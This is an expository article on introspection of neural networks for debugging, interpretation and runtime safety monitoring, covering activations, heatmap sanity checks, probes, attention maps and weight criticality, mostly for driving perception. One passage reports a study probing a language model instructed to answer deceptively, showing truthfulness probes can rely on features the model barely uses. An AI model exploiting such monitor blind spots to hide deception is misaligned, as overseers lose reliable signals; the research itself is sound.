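# Neural network introspection for debugging, interpretation and safety assurance

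## What introspection means and what safety assurance requires

Neural network introspection is the examination of a deep neural network's internal values, both those its units produce for a given input and the parameters set by training. A deep neural network learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, so an engineer who reads its source code learns almost nothing about why it mistook a cyclist for a signpost. Engineers first used introspection to debug and interpret networks. Increasingly, they use it while a network is running to warn that its output may be wrong. This use requires much stronger evidence, because a machine may act on the result before a person sees it.

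### Inside a pedestrian detector

Take the network in an automated car that finds pedestrians in camera images. The image enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes through a series of layers, each made up of many simple units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and in most vision networks replaces a negative result with zero:

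a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. For example, a unit might have weights of −1 and 2 and a constant of −0.5, and receive the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right. Its activation is then 1.1. If the two pixels are swapped, the sum falls to −1, so the activation is zero. The unit is a crude edge detector because it responds to a dark pixel on the left of a bright one but does not respond to the reverse.

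Image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position, so the activations form a map of where in the picture a pattern occurs. A layer produces many such maps, called channels. The part of a detector that extracts features is called its backbone, and ResNet-50 is a common choice. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) reads the activations at four stages of ResNet-50, which have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. The early stages keep the fine detail that helps with small or half-hidden objects, while the later ones encode the kind of scene. The last part of the detector turns these maps into boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

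During training, a program compares the detector's boxes with boxes that human annotators drew, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many images. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the activations change from one image to the next.

Some newer detectors, and nearly all language models, also contain transformer layers. In these layers, each position in the input (a patch of the image or a piece of a word) draws on the other positions to varying degrees. The layer computes a relevance score for each pair of positions and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table of these shares is called the attention map. The shares themselves are called "attention weights", an unfortunate name because the layer computes them afresh for every input,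 so they behave like activations.

None of these numbers is labelled "error". When the detector misses a pedestrian, it may output no box at all. There is then no low score to raise suspicion, and the planning software receives a scene without that pedestrian. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) call such failures silent in *TRIM*, which presents a monitor for detectors that use laser scans.

### Two uses of the word

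In their survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) define introspection as examining a network's internal states or structure, such as neuron activations, layer outputs, attention maps and learned weights. They treat it as related to runtime monitoring but distinct from it, and as useful mainly for understanding, debugging and interpreting a network. They add that safety mechanisms can also use its findings.

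For this account they cite a 2024 review by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, which uses the word quite differently. It defines introspection as a mechanism that continuously monitors an automated car's perception and detects its errors while the car is driving. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman want a separate word because a network can fail without a hardware fault such as a broken camera, when its training data contained nothing like the scene in front of it. The mechanism can use raw sensor data, the perception function's intermediate or final outputs, or any combination of these, so a program that examined only the camera image, and not the network, would qualify.

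*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term differently, placing "introspection" under input monitoring and the reading of hidden layers under a separate heading.

The runtime use of the term "introspection" comes from robotics. Morris's 2007 doctoral thesis on robots for mines and tunnels, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, used it for a framework in which a robot models and monitors its own computational state so that it can cope when hardware fails or its software relies on a wrong assumption. In 2015, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues applied the term to classifiers in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*. They call a classifier introspective if it is confident when it is right and highly uncertain when it is wrong.

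Their reason has to do with how bad each kind of mistake is. A robot car can stop or go, and its classifier gives a probability p that something is in the way. Suppose that hitting an object is nine times as bad as stopping for nothing. The expected loss is then 9p for going and 1 − p for stopping, so the car should stop whenever p is above 0.1. If there is an object in the way and the classifier puts p at 0.3, the car still stops, even though the classifier rates a clear road as more likely. If it puts p at 0.02, the car drives on. Grimmett and colleagues point out that for automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver, the needless stop is the worse mistake. None of this requires examining the classifier's internals, and the classifiers they compared (support vector machines, random forests and Gaussian processes among them) were not deep networks.

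In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used a deep network as the monitor. They trained it on raw camera frames, and on the motion between frames, to predict when a small drone's depth estimates would be unreliable. If the network's score rose above 0.5, the drone broke off its plan and moved for three seconds without turning, to give the camera a better view. In tethered flights through dense woodland, the drone covered more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing. The monitor deliberately ignored the vision system's internals, because a predictor that reads only the image works with any vision system and can warn before that system has run. In their tests it also predicted unreliable estimates better than the depth estimator's own uncertainty did.

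The monitors in the robotics work behind the runtime use of "introspection" read a robot's operating state, a classifier's probabilities and a camera's pictures, but not the hidden layers of the network they were meant to check. More recent work does examine a network's internals. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues describe introspection as building monitors that observe a detector's internal states in particular, and Keser and Knoll regard such monitors as the more promising recent direction. The two uses are converging on a workable convention in which introspection means reading a network's internal states or structure, whether an engineer does it offline or a program does it at runtime. By that convention, the drone's runtime monitor did not perform introspection. A third sense concerns a language model's reports about its own internal states, the subject of *Emergent Introspective Awareness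 in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) find the current evidence for this kind of introspection insufficient.

The 2024 review also supplies the classification of runtime methods that later papers on driving tend to start from. Yatbaz and colleagues sort the methods into four groups by how they arrive at a verdict:

- **Confidence** methods use the network's own certainty, usually after some repair. They may recalibrate the scores, compare the answers of several networks, or run one network repeatedly with random units switched off.
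- **Performance-metric** methods estimate how well the network is doing on the present input, for instance its accuracy. Nobody can compute that figure on the road, because no annotator has labelled the scene.
- **Inconsistency** methods look for disagreement between sensors or algorithms that ought to agree, such as an object detector and an object tracker. They fail when both are wrong together.
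- **Past-experience** methods store records of earlier situations and look up the present one. The records may be places, visual features or patterns of activation.

Monitors in the same group can take their input from different parts of the system. An estimate of accuracy can come from the image or from a hidden layer, and activations can be used for a confidence score or for a store of past patterns. *TRIM*, by Yatbaz and colleagues, is inconsistent on this point. It first lists the four groups, but when it goes through them one by one, it discusses "activation-space methods" where past experience should come.

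### Diagnostic tools, runtime monitors and safeguards

Suppose an engineer reviews a detector's nighttime failures and finds that a certain group of units stays close to zero whenever the detector misses a person in dark clothing. The method she used to find this is a diagnostic tool. It can be useful even if it is slow and fairly often wrong, because she can check its hints against other evidence before she changes anything.

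A program that checks the same units on every frame as the car drives, and raises an alarm when their activity drops, is a runtime monitor. Schotschneider and colleagues restrict the term to monitors that sit outside the network, leave it unmodified, and observe its inputs, internal representations or outputs. The manufacturer can add such a monitor without retraining the network or invalidating any existing certification. A safeguard, by contrast, is a barrier at the network's input or output that blocks unsafe decisions, typically using little information about its internals. For example, a rule could cap the car's speed on unlit roads regardless of the units' activity.

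An alarm has to lead to some action. In the scheme of Yatbaz and colleagues, a car hands over control if it still has a driver in reserve, and otherwise carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Research has concentrated on the alarm itself, and Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies do no more than raise a simple flag.

Schotschneider and colleagues survey sixteen published monitors and grade inputs, internal representations and outputs as places to look for three kinds of trouble: errors on familiar input, errors on out-of-distribution input (input unlike the training data), and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the input on purpose to fool the network. Internal representations get the highest grade for all three, but the grades, which run from one to three ticks, sum up a reading of the literature rather than the results of a common experiment. The monitors are also loosely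 selected. Schotschneider and colleagues say they include only monitors that need no training-time data, yet one of the sixteen records the range of each neuron's activations during training and flags anything outside it. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Ferreira and colleagues are more cautious, describing conflicting results across the field and citing an earlier study in which several methods did poorly on re-testing after good results in the original papers.

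### What assurance adds

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, describes assurance as confidence that a system will work as required and not cause harm, based on justified beliefs about the system and its environment. In many industries the developer has to set out that justification in a safety case. The practice grew out of disasters, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The argument covers only that application and environment, so evidence that a detector is safe at walking pace in a warehouse does not show that it is safe on a motorway.

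Traditional vehicle safety engineering deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone without having any fault. The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the term "functional insufficiency". The insufficiency may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody provided for, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. It contributes to dangerous behaviour when a condition in the scene, called the triggering condition, activates it. For the pedestrian detector, the insufficiency would be its poor recognition of dark clothing, and the triggering condition would be an unlit street with a pedestrian on it.

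Schotschneider and colleagues put a different definition in quotation marks, "an insufficiency inherent in the system that may lead to hazards", which is not the standard's wording. The difference matters a little here because their version omits the triggering condition, which a runtime monitor has some chance of detecting as it occurs. The ISO definition of a fallback allows for such detection, since it includes the response of a driver or an automated system after a functional insufficiency is detected.

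### Counting a monitor's mistakes

An argument for relying on a monitor needs to say how often the monitor is wrong, and in which direction. The test of *TRIM* provides real figures. Yatbaz and colleagues ran a fixed detector on 6,019 frames of recorded driving and counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. There were 918 such frames. The monitor gave every frame a score between 0 and 1, with an alarm from 0.5 upwards. The rates they report, averaged over three training runs, work out at roughly these counts:

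| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector missed a road user | 607 | 311 | 918 |
| Detector missed none | 1,887 | 3,214 | 5,101 |
| Total | 2,494 | 3,525 | 6,019 |

The missed-error rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of real errors for which the monitor raises no alarm, here 311 out of 918, or 34%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good frames for which it raises an alarm, here 1,887 out of 5,101, or 37%. The recordings have two labelled frames per second, so the whole test covers about 50 minutes of driving. The monitor therefore raises false alarms on an average of nearly 38 frames per minute, though consecutive false alarms may amount to one long alarm.

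Both rates depend on the threshold. When the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of errors, *TRIM*'s false-alarm rate rises to 76%. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of errors caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. *TRIM* has an AUROC of 0.704.

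A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. In one of Keser and Knoll's comparisons, their monitor had the best AUROC, 0.91 against 0.89 for a simpler monitor, but at the threshold in use it missed 21% of the error frames, while the simpler one missed 6%.

All of these figures also depend on what the tester counts as a bad case. In the *TRIM* test, an overlooked truck counts the same as an overlooked pedestrian. Many other studies count any out-of-distribution input as bad. Ferreira and colleagues object that a network may handle a strange scene correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so they would rather score monitors on whether they catch wrong predictions.

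The scores from *TRIM* could already help an engineer find a detector's errors, but they aren't enough for a car to act on alone. An engineer who reviewed the 2,494 flagged frames would find a genuine miss in about one of every four, compared with fewer than one in six among frames picked at random, and would lose some time to false alarms. A car that braked on the same alarms would brake unnecessarily three times out of four and would fail to brake for a third of the detector's errors. Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor as a supervisory signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

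## How activations, attention maps and weights are read, and how far each reading can be trusted

Every monitor like *TRIM* starts by reading values from a running network. The ways of doing this differ in what they require and what conclusions they support. The network produces activations and attention maps with each prediction, while a heatmap takes extra computation and a probe needs labelled examples. Weights are the same for every input, which limits their use while the network runs.

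### Activations

To record activations, an engineer attaches a short piece of code, called a hook, to a layer. Whenever the network processes an input, the hook copies that layer's output into memory. Copying takes little time and does not affect the network's answer, so a monitor can read the activations for every input.

The amount of data makes activations difficult to monitor. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the third stage of ResNet-50 outputs 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 positions each, or about 200,000 numbers. Engineers usually reduce this to 1,024 numbers by averaging each map, which discards all information about position. Suppose one map has an activation of 8 where a distant pedestrian stands and zero at the other 195 positions. Its average is 0.04, so a monitor that sees only averages can't distinguish it from a map with an activation of 0.04 everywhere. Taking each map's maximum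 instead would keep the pedestrian's 8, but then a single noisy position can determine the result.

An engineer who wants to know what a unit responds to can search a dataset for the images that activate it most. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of networks, describes a more systematic version called network dissection. It uses images in which people have outlined and named the objects, and measures how well the area where the unit is active matches each object. If a unit is active over 300 pixels, a wheel covers 400, and the two areas share 200, the match is 200 out of the 500 pixels that either covers, or 0.4. Without a dataset, a program can start from an arbitrary image and adjust its pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The resulting pictures are often strange, and the survey cites a study in which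 natural images helped people predict a unit's responses better than these pictures did.

These searches can easily produce a neat but wrong explanation of what a unit does. A dataset without wheelchairs can't reveal that a unit responds to wheelchairs. The ten images that activate a unit most also show only the top of its range, and it may respond moderately to many other things. Some units respond to several unrelated patterns (polysemanticity), which attackers can exploit. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, with only a few active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024 and lists its faults, including features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change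 when the training is repeated with a different random seed.

A description such as "this unit detects dogs" therefore needs a test. The usual test is ablation, which means setting the unit to zero and running the network again. If the description is right, the network should get worse at recognising dogs and stay about as good at everything else. But the result can depend on which other units the engineer has changed, and removing some units has no effect at all. Räuker and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods generate hypotheses, which researchers too often present as conclusions.

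### Heatmaps

A heatmap scores how much each region of an input contributed to a particular output. The simplest kind shows the gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the output's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A program computes the gradients for all pixels at once by working backwards from the output through the layers.

Grad-CAM stops this backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its maps still record position but already respond to things like parts of objects. Let y be the score of the class to be explained, Aₖ the k-th map in that layer, and Z the number of positions in a map. The method first gives each map a coefficient, the average gradient over its positions, and then adds up the maps:

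αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

A detector might have one map that responds to legs, with a coefficient of 0.5 for "pedestrian", and another that responds to foliage, with a coefficient of −0.2. Where the activations are 4 and 1, the heatmap's value is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, which the maximum turns into zero, so the heatmap leaves out evidence against the class. The heatmap is also coarse, at 14 by 14 positions for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used, but it differs by class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

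Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the Grad-CAM heatmap by multiplying it by the output of guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each unit during the backward pass. The resulting picture shows details such as the stripes of a tiger cat. Guided backpropagation on its own gave almost identical pictures for "cat" and "dog", an early sign that the method might be unreliable.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works on a different principle. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity to be shared out, with the total staying the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. A unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to each of its inputs i a share in proportion to what that input contributed, its activation times its weight:

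Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

If Rₖ is 6 and three inputs contributed 2, 2 and −1, the total contribution is 3 and the shares are 4, 4 and −2, which add up to 6. If the third contribution were −3.9, the total would be only 0.1 and the shares would be 120, 120 and −234. Practical versions therefore modify the rule where the denominator is near zero. Bach and colleagues define a set of constraints and note that many rules satisfy it. One of their examples preserves the total exactly but gives every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the decision.

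### Whether a heatmap depends on the network

A heatmap that highlights a pedestrian may only be picking out the edges in the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap can help to debug a network only if it changes when the network changes. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer after another, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

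When the network's layers were randomised, the heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird stayed visible through many layers of randomisation. The signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, but a person looking at the pictures would have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels had no relation to the images. The heatmaps that failed these tests looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network.

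*When Explanations Lie* (2019) supports the criticism for methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and most forms of relevance propagation. It traces their failure to a convergence in the modified pass that makes many of them insensitive to the class they are meant to explain.

Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped to invent relevance propagation, criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They showed that a heatmap of pure noise gets close to the best possible score, because two sets of noise never resemble each other. They also found that heatmaps should stay partly similar when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still ignore smooth regions such as a lake or a lawn, and a faithful heatmap should still show those regions as irrelevant. Finally, they blurred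 patches of images in the order that each heatmap ranked them and measured how the network's confidence changed. On this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and the method passed. Its heatmaps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

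The weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found still affects at least one recent method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of the classifier VGG16 and found that the heatmaps of a variant of relevance propagation kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Plain gradient maps scored between 0.19 and 0.42 on the similarity measures used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the randomisation tests as necessary for a method to count as an explanation, but not as enough to show that it is useful. The work of Binder and colleagues suggests that this requirement is a little too strict when the test randomises only the top layers.

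Covering parts of the image tests more directly whether the highlighted region affected the output. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, reports that the scores depend on the size of the patches, on what replaces them, and on whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or in the correct one. A grey square over a pedestrian also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the square itself. Before relying on a heatmap, an engineer should at least try more than one kind of replacement.

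Grad-CAM is fast enough for runtime use on many systems, since it needs only one forward pass and one partial backward pass. But it may not help with a detector's worst failures, because a heatmap explains a score, and a missed pedestrian may leave no score to explain. Heatmaps are more useful offline, where an engineer knows that a pedestrian was there and can investigate what suppressed the detection, or can cluster thousands of heatmaps to find recurring causes of error.

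### Probes

A probe turns a layer's activations into the answer to a chosen question, such as whether a statement is true or a scene is dark. The engineer collects inputs with known answers, records the activations for each, and trains a small classifier on them while the network stays as it is. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form, in which h is the vector of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns:

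p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With activations of 2, 0 and 1, probe weights of 1.5, −1 and −0.5, and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 0.82. After training, the probe needs only one multiplication per activation, so it can run on every input with almost no extra computation. Developers already use probes this way to monitor language models.

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the property can be decoded from the layer. The network may still not use that property, for two separate reasons.

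An accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this with probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task in which each distinct word had one of 45 randomly assigned tags wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units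 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy only slightly. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Linear part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The word itself is probably easier to identify from the first layer, and knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech.

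The other reason is that a network can carry information that it does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a transformer that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the directions it relied on from the activations. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Since any damage to the activations might make the predictions worse, they separately tested the effect of removing an equal number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

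| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 kinds) | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases quite well in BERT's activations, yet BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Removing part of speech did much more harm. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, since removing them cut word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the removal took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm.

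An unchanged output isn't conclusive either. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same procedure to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Even removing information about the task's labels, which the model must surely use, hardly changed performance. The paper's explanation is that the activations hold the information in several redundant forms and the procedure removes too little of it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a small probe can miss information that the layer holds in a complicated form.

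In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a finer intervention to test a probe for truthfulness. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Google's language model, to judge factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively, and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on it. Only 12 features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. The probe's reading moved far more when they removed the features that only it relied on.

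The contrast is smaller in their stricter check, where they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. These results come from one model and one kind of question, but they show how a probe can be accurate while relying largely on numbers that have little influence on the answer.

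A probe that merely correlates with errors can still raise useful alarms in a runtime monitor, but the correlation may break. If a later round of training changes how the model arrives at its answers but leaves the correlated features alone, the probe will keep giving the old reading. Evidence that the model uses the features gives some reason to expect the probe to keep working. Without that evidence, an engineer has to test the probe again after each change.

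### Attention maps

A transformer layer usually has several parallel units called heads, each of which computes its own attention map. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps for every input. The maps grow quickly with the length of the text, and a text of 1,000 word pieces gives each map a million entries. Many fast implementations save time by never storing the whole map, so a monitor that needs it may slow the model down.

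*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the shares in an attention map measure importance, as people tend to assume because the shares are positive and add up to one. On a range of language tasks, the learned shares often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different shares could lead to the same prediction. This can happen because a layer multiplies each share by a vector from the corresponding position and adds up the results. If a film review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and the two words supply nearly the same vector, then shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have nearly the same effect as shares of 0.1 and 0.9. A map that gives "awful" the larger share therefore doesn't show that the prediction depended more on that word.

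In *Attention is not not Explanation*, published later the same year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in reply that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the term. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention shares with equal ones to see whether the task needs attention at all. The second trains the model from several random starting points to measure how much the shares vary between runs. The third uses frozen weights from already trained models, and the fourth trains a whole model to produce misleading shares. Even where misleading shares existed, they did badly in the test with frozen weights, which suggests that the learned shares carry information that the substitutes lack.

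The two findings are compatible. Jain and Wallace show that an attention map need not be the only explanation of a prediction, so it shouldn't be cited as proof of why the model gave its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the learned map isn't arbitrary. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* predicted that the debate would not end soon.

The dispute began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, but attention is harder to interpret in transformers. After a few layers, the vector at each position mixes information from many others, so a large attention share for the word "not" in layer ten may have little to do with that word. A common remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace the shares back to the input. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared rollout with other heatmap methods for image transformers.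 The test blanked out the 196 patches of each image one by one, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and scored each method by the difference in how well the prediction survived. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, rollout scored 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34, and the paper's own method 0.38. On a two-class set the gap was wider, with scores of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.46. Blanking out patches has the drawbacks described above, but rollout came last on both sets.

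Attention maps can still be used as input to a monitor, such as one that looks for unsupported statements in a language model's summary of a document. For each word the model writes, the monitor would add up each head's attention to the document and, separately, its attention to the model's own earlier words. If the document's share for some heads is usually around 0.7 but drops to 0.2 during one sentence, the model may be continuing its own text rather than drawing on the source. A linear probe trained on sentences that people have marked as supported or unsupported can learn which heads matter and turn their shares into a score.

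This use doesn't require settling the dispute, because the pattern only has to differ between good and bad sentences, and the missed-error and false-alarm rates will show whether it does. This method will inevitably miss some errors, since a model can attend closely to a document and still copy the wrong date from it.

### Weights

Weights are the only part of a network that an engineer can inspect without running it, but she can learn little from them alone. A single layer may hold millions of weights, and Räuker and colleagues note that many networks still work, sometimes after a little retraining, when all but a small fraction have been removed. She can learn more by changing some weights and seeing what happens. For example, a program can search for the largest set of weights that it can switch off without hurting performance on one kind of image. The remaining weights are the ones the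 network needs for that kind of image.

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, applied the idea to safety by borrowing a practice from car software, where engineers look for single points of failure, components whose breakdown alone could be fatal. They set one filter (the set of weights that produces one channel) to zero at a time in an image classifier and recorded the effect on each test image. If the network still chose the right class, the filter's criticality was the drop in confidence, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 counts as 0.35. If a wrong class won with confidence q, the criticality was 1/(1 − q), with a ceiling of 2 once q reached 0.5. A negative value means the network did better without the filter.

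Diviš and Hrúz tested four image classifiers on 150 images each of mountain bikes and street signs. In VGG16 and ResNet50V2, no small group of filters had much influence on accuracy. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which save computation by squeezing many channels into a few, several filters had a criticality above 1, meaning that losing just one of them could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Diviš and Hrúz had also suspected that these filters allowed adversarial attacks to succeed. The experiment did not confirm this, since switching the filters off generally failed to restore the right answer.

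The method can miss weaknesses. It used only images that the network classified with a confidence above 0.8, and borderline images are likely to be more fragile. If two filters can stand in for each other, removing only one has no effect, so both look unimportant. A memory fault could also set a weight to a huge value, which may do more damage than setting it to zero. VGG16 has 4,224 filters in its convolutional layers, so a full pass over 150 images takes more than 600,000 runs of the network, which is feasible before a release but not while the vehicle is driving. To use the results for protection on the road, Diviš and Hrúz suggest keeping critical weights in two places in memory and comparing the copies, or computing the critical parts twice.

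An engineer can also compare weights after a manufacturer fine-tunes a detector, that is, trains it further on new data such as night scenes. She subtracts the old weights from the new ones and divides the size of the difference in each layer by the size of that layer's original weights. If every layer up to and including the twentieth is unchanged, a given input produces exactly the same activations in those layers as before, so a probe on the twentieth layer gives the same reading. She still has to check whether that reading predicts errors as well as it used to, because the later layers, and therefore the detector's errors, may have changed.

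The size of a nonzero difference between the old and new weights is a poor guide to how much the network's behaviour has changed. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, an engineer could double all the weights and the constant feeding a unit, halve the weights leading out of it, and get the same outputs for every input. Even when Binder and colleagues replaced the weights of single layers in ResNet-34 with random values, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones, because the network has connections that carry much of the information around each layer. By contrast, a small change in a sensitive place can alter the outputs a lot. Comparing weights can show the engineer which layers an update has altered, but she has to run both versions on the same inputs to find out how the update changed the network's behaviour.

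A score computed from the weights alone is the same for every input, because the weights stay fixed while the network runs. It can't distinguish a frame with a missed pedestrian from a perfect one, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A monitor can instead compute how the weights would change if training continued on the present input. *Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) does this for the last layer of an image classifier. It takes the gradient of the training error with respect to that layer's weights, as if every class were the correct answer at once, and feeds it to a small second network that makes the final prediction. This takes one backward pass, without updating the weights. On noisy images, the combined system was 4% more robust and had 42% less calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On images like those in the training set, the paper's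 analysis predicts no benefit. The gradient is also large, with one number for every weight in the last layer, or about two million for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes.

### Offline and runtime uses compared

| Reading | Use offline | Use for each input at runtime | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Find the inputs that excite a unit, then test the guess by ablation | Yes, as a by-product of the prediction | A summary can hide small objects, and a unit may respond to unrelated patterns |
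| Heatmap | Look for the image regions behind a known error | Possible, at the cost of a backward pass for each score | It may show edges in the image more than the network's reasons |
| Probe | Test whether a layer contains a property | Yes, at very low cost once trained | The probe may have memorised the task, or the network may not use the property |
| Attention map | Trace where a layer draws its information from | Yes, if the software stores the map | Different maps can give the same output |
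| Weights | Find critical filters and locate what an update changed | No, though a monitor can check them for corruption | The size of a change says little about its effect |
| Gradients of the weights | Study which inputs fit the training poorly | Yes, with one backward pass | They may add nothing on familiar inputs |

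## Finding the causes of errors and turning them into checks

A heatmap or an ablation can help an engineer understand a single error, but a test run usually produces hundreds or thousands, and she needs to know which share a cause. Sorting them by eye is slow, and she can easily overlook a rare cause. Several methods sort the errors using the network's internal readings. Others turn a known cause, or a known fact about the world, into a test that a program can run on every input.

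### How HUDD groups errors

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), a method for debugging networks that process images. The researchers developed it with IEE, which makes sensing systems for car interiors. One of IEE's networks classifies a driver's gaze from a picture of the eye into one of eight directions, such as top left or middle right.

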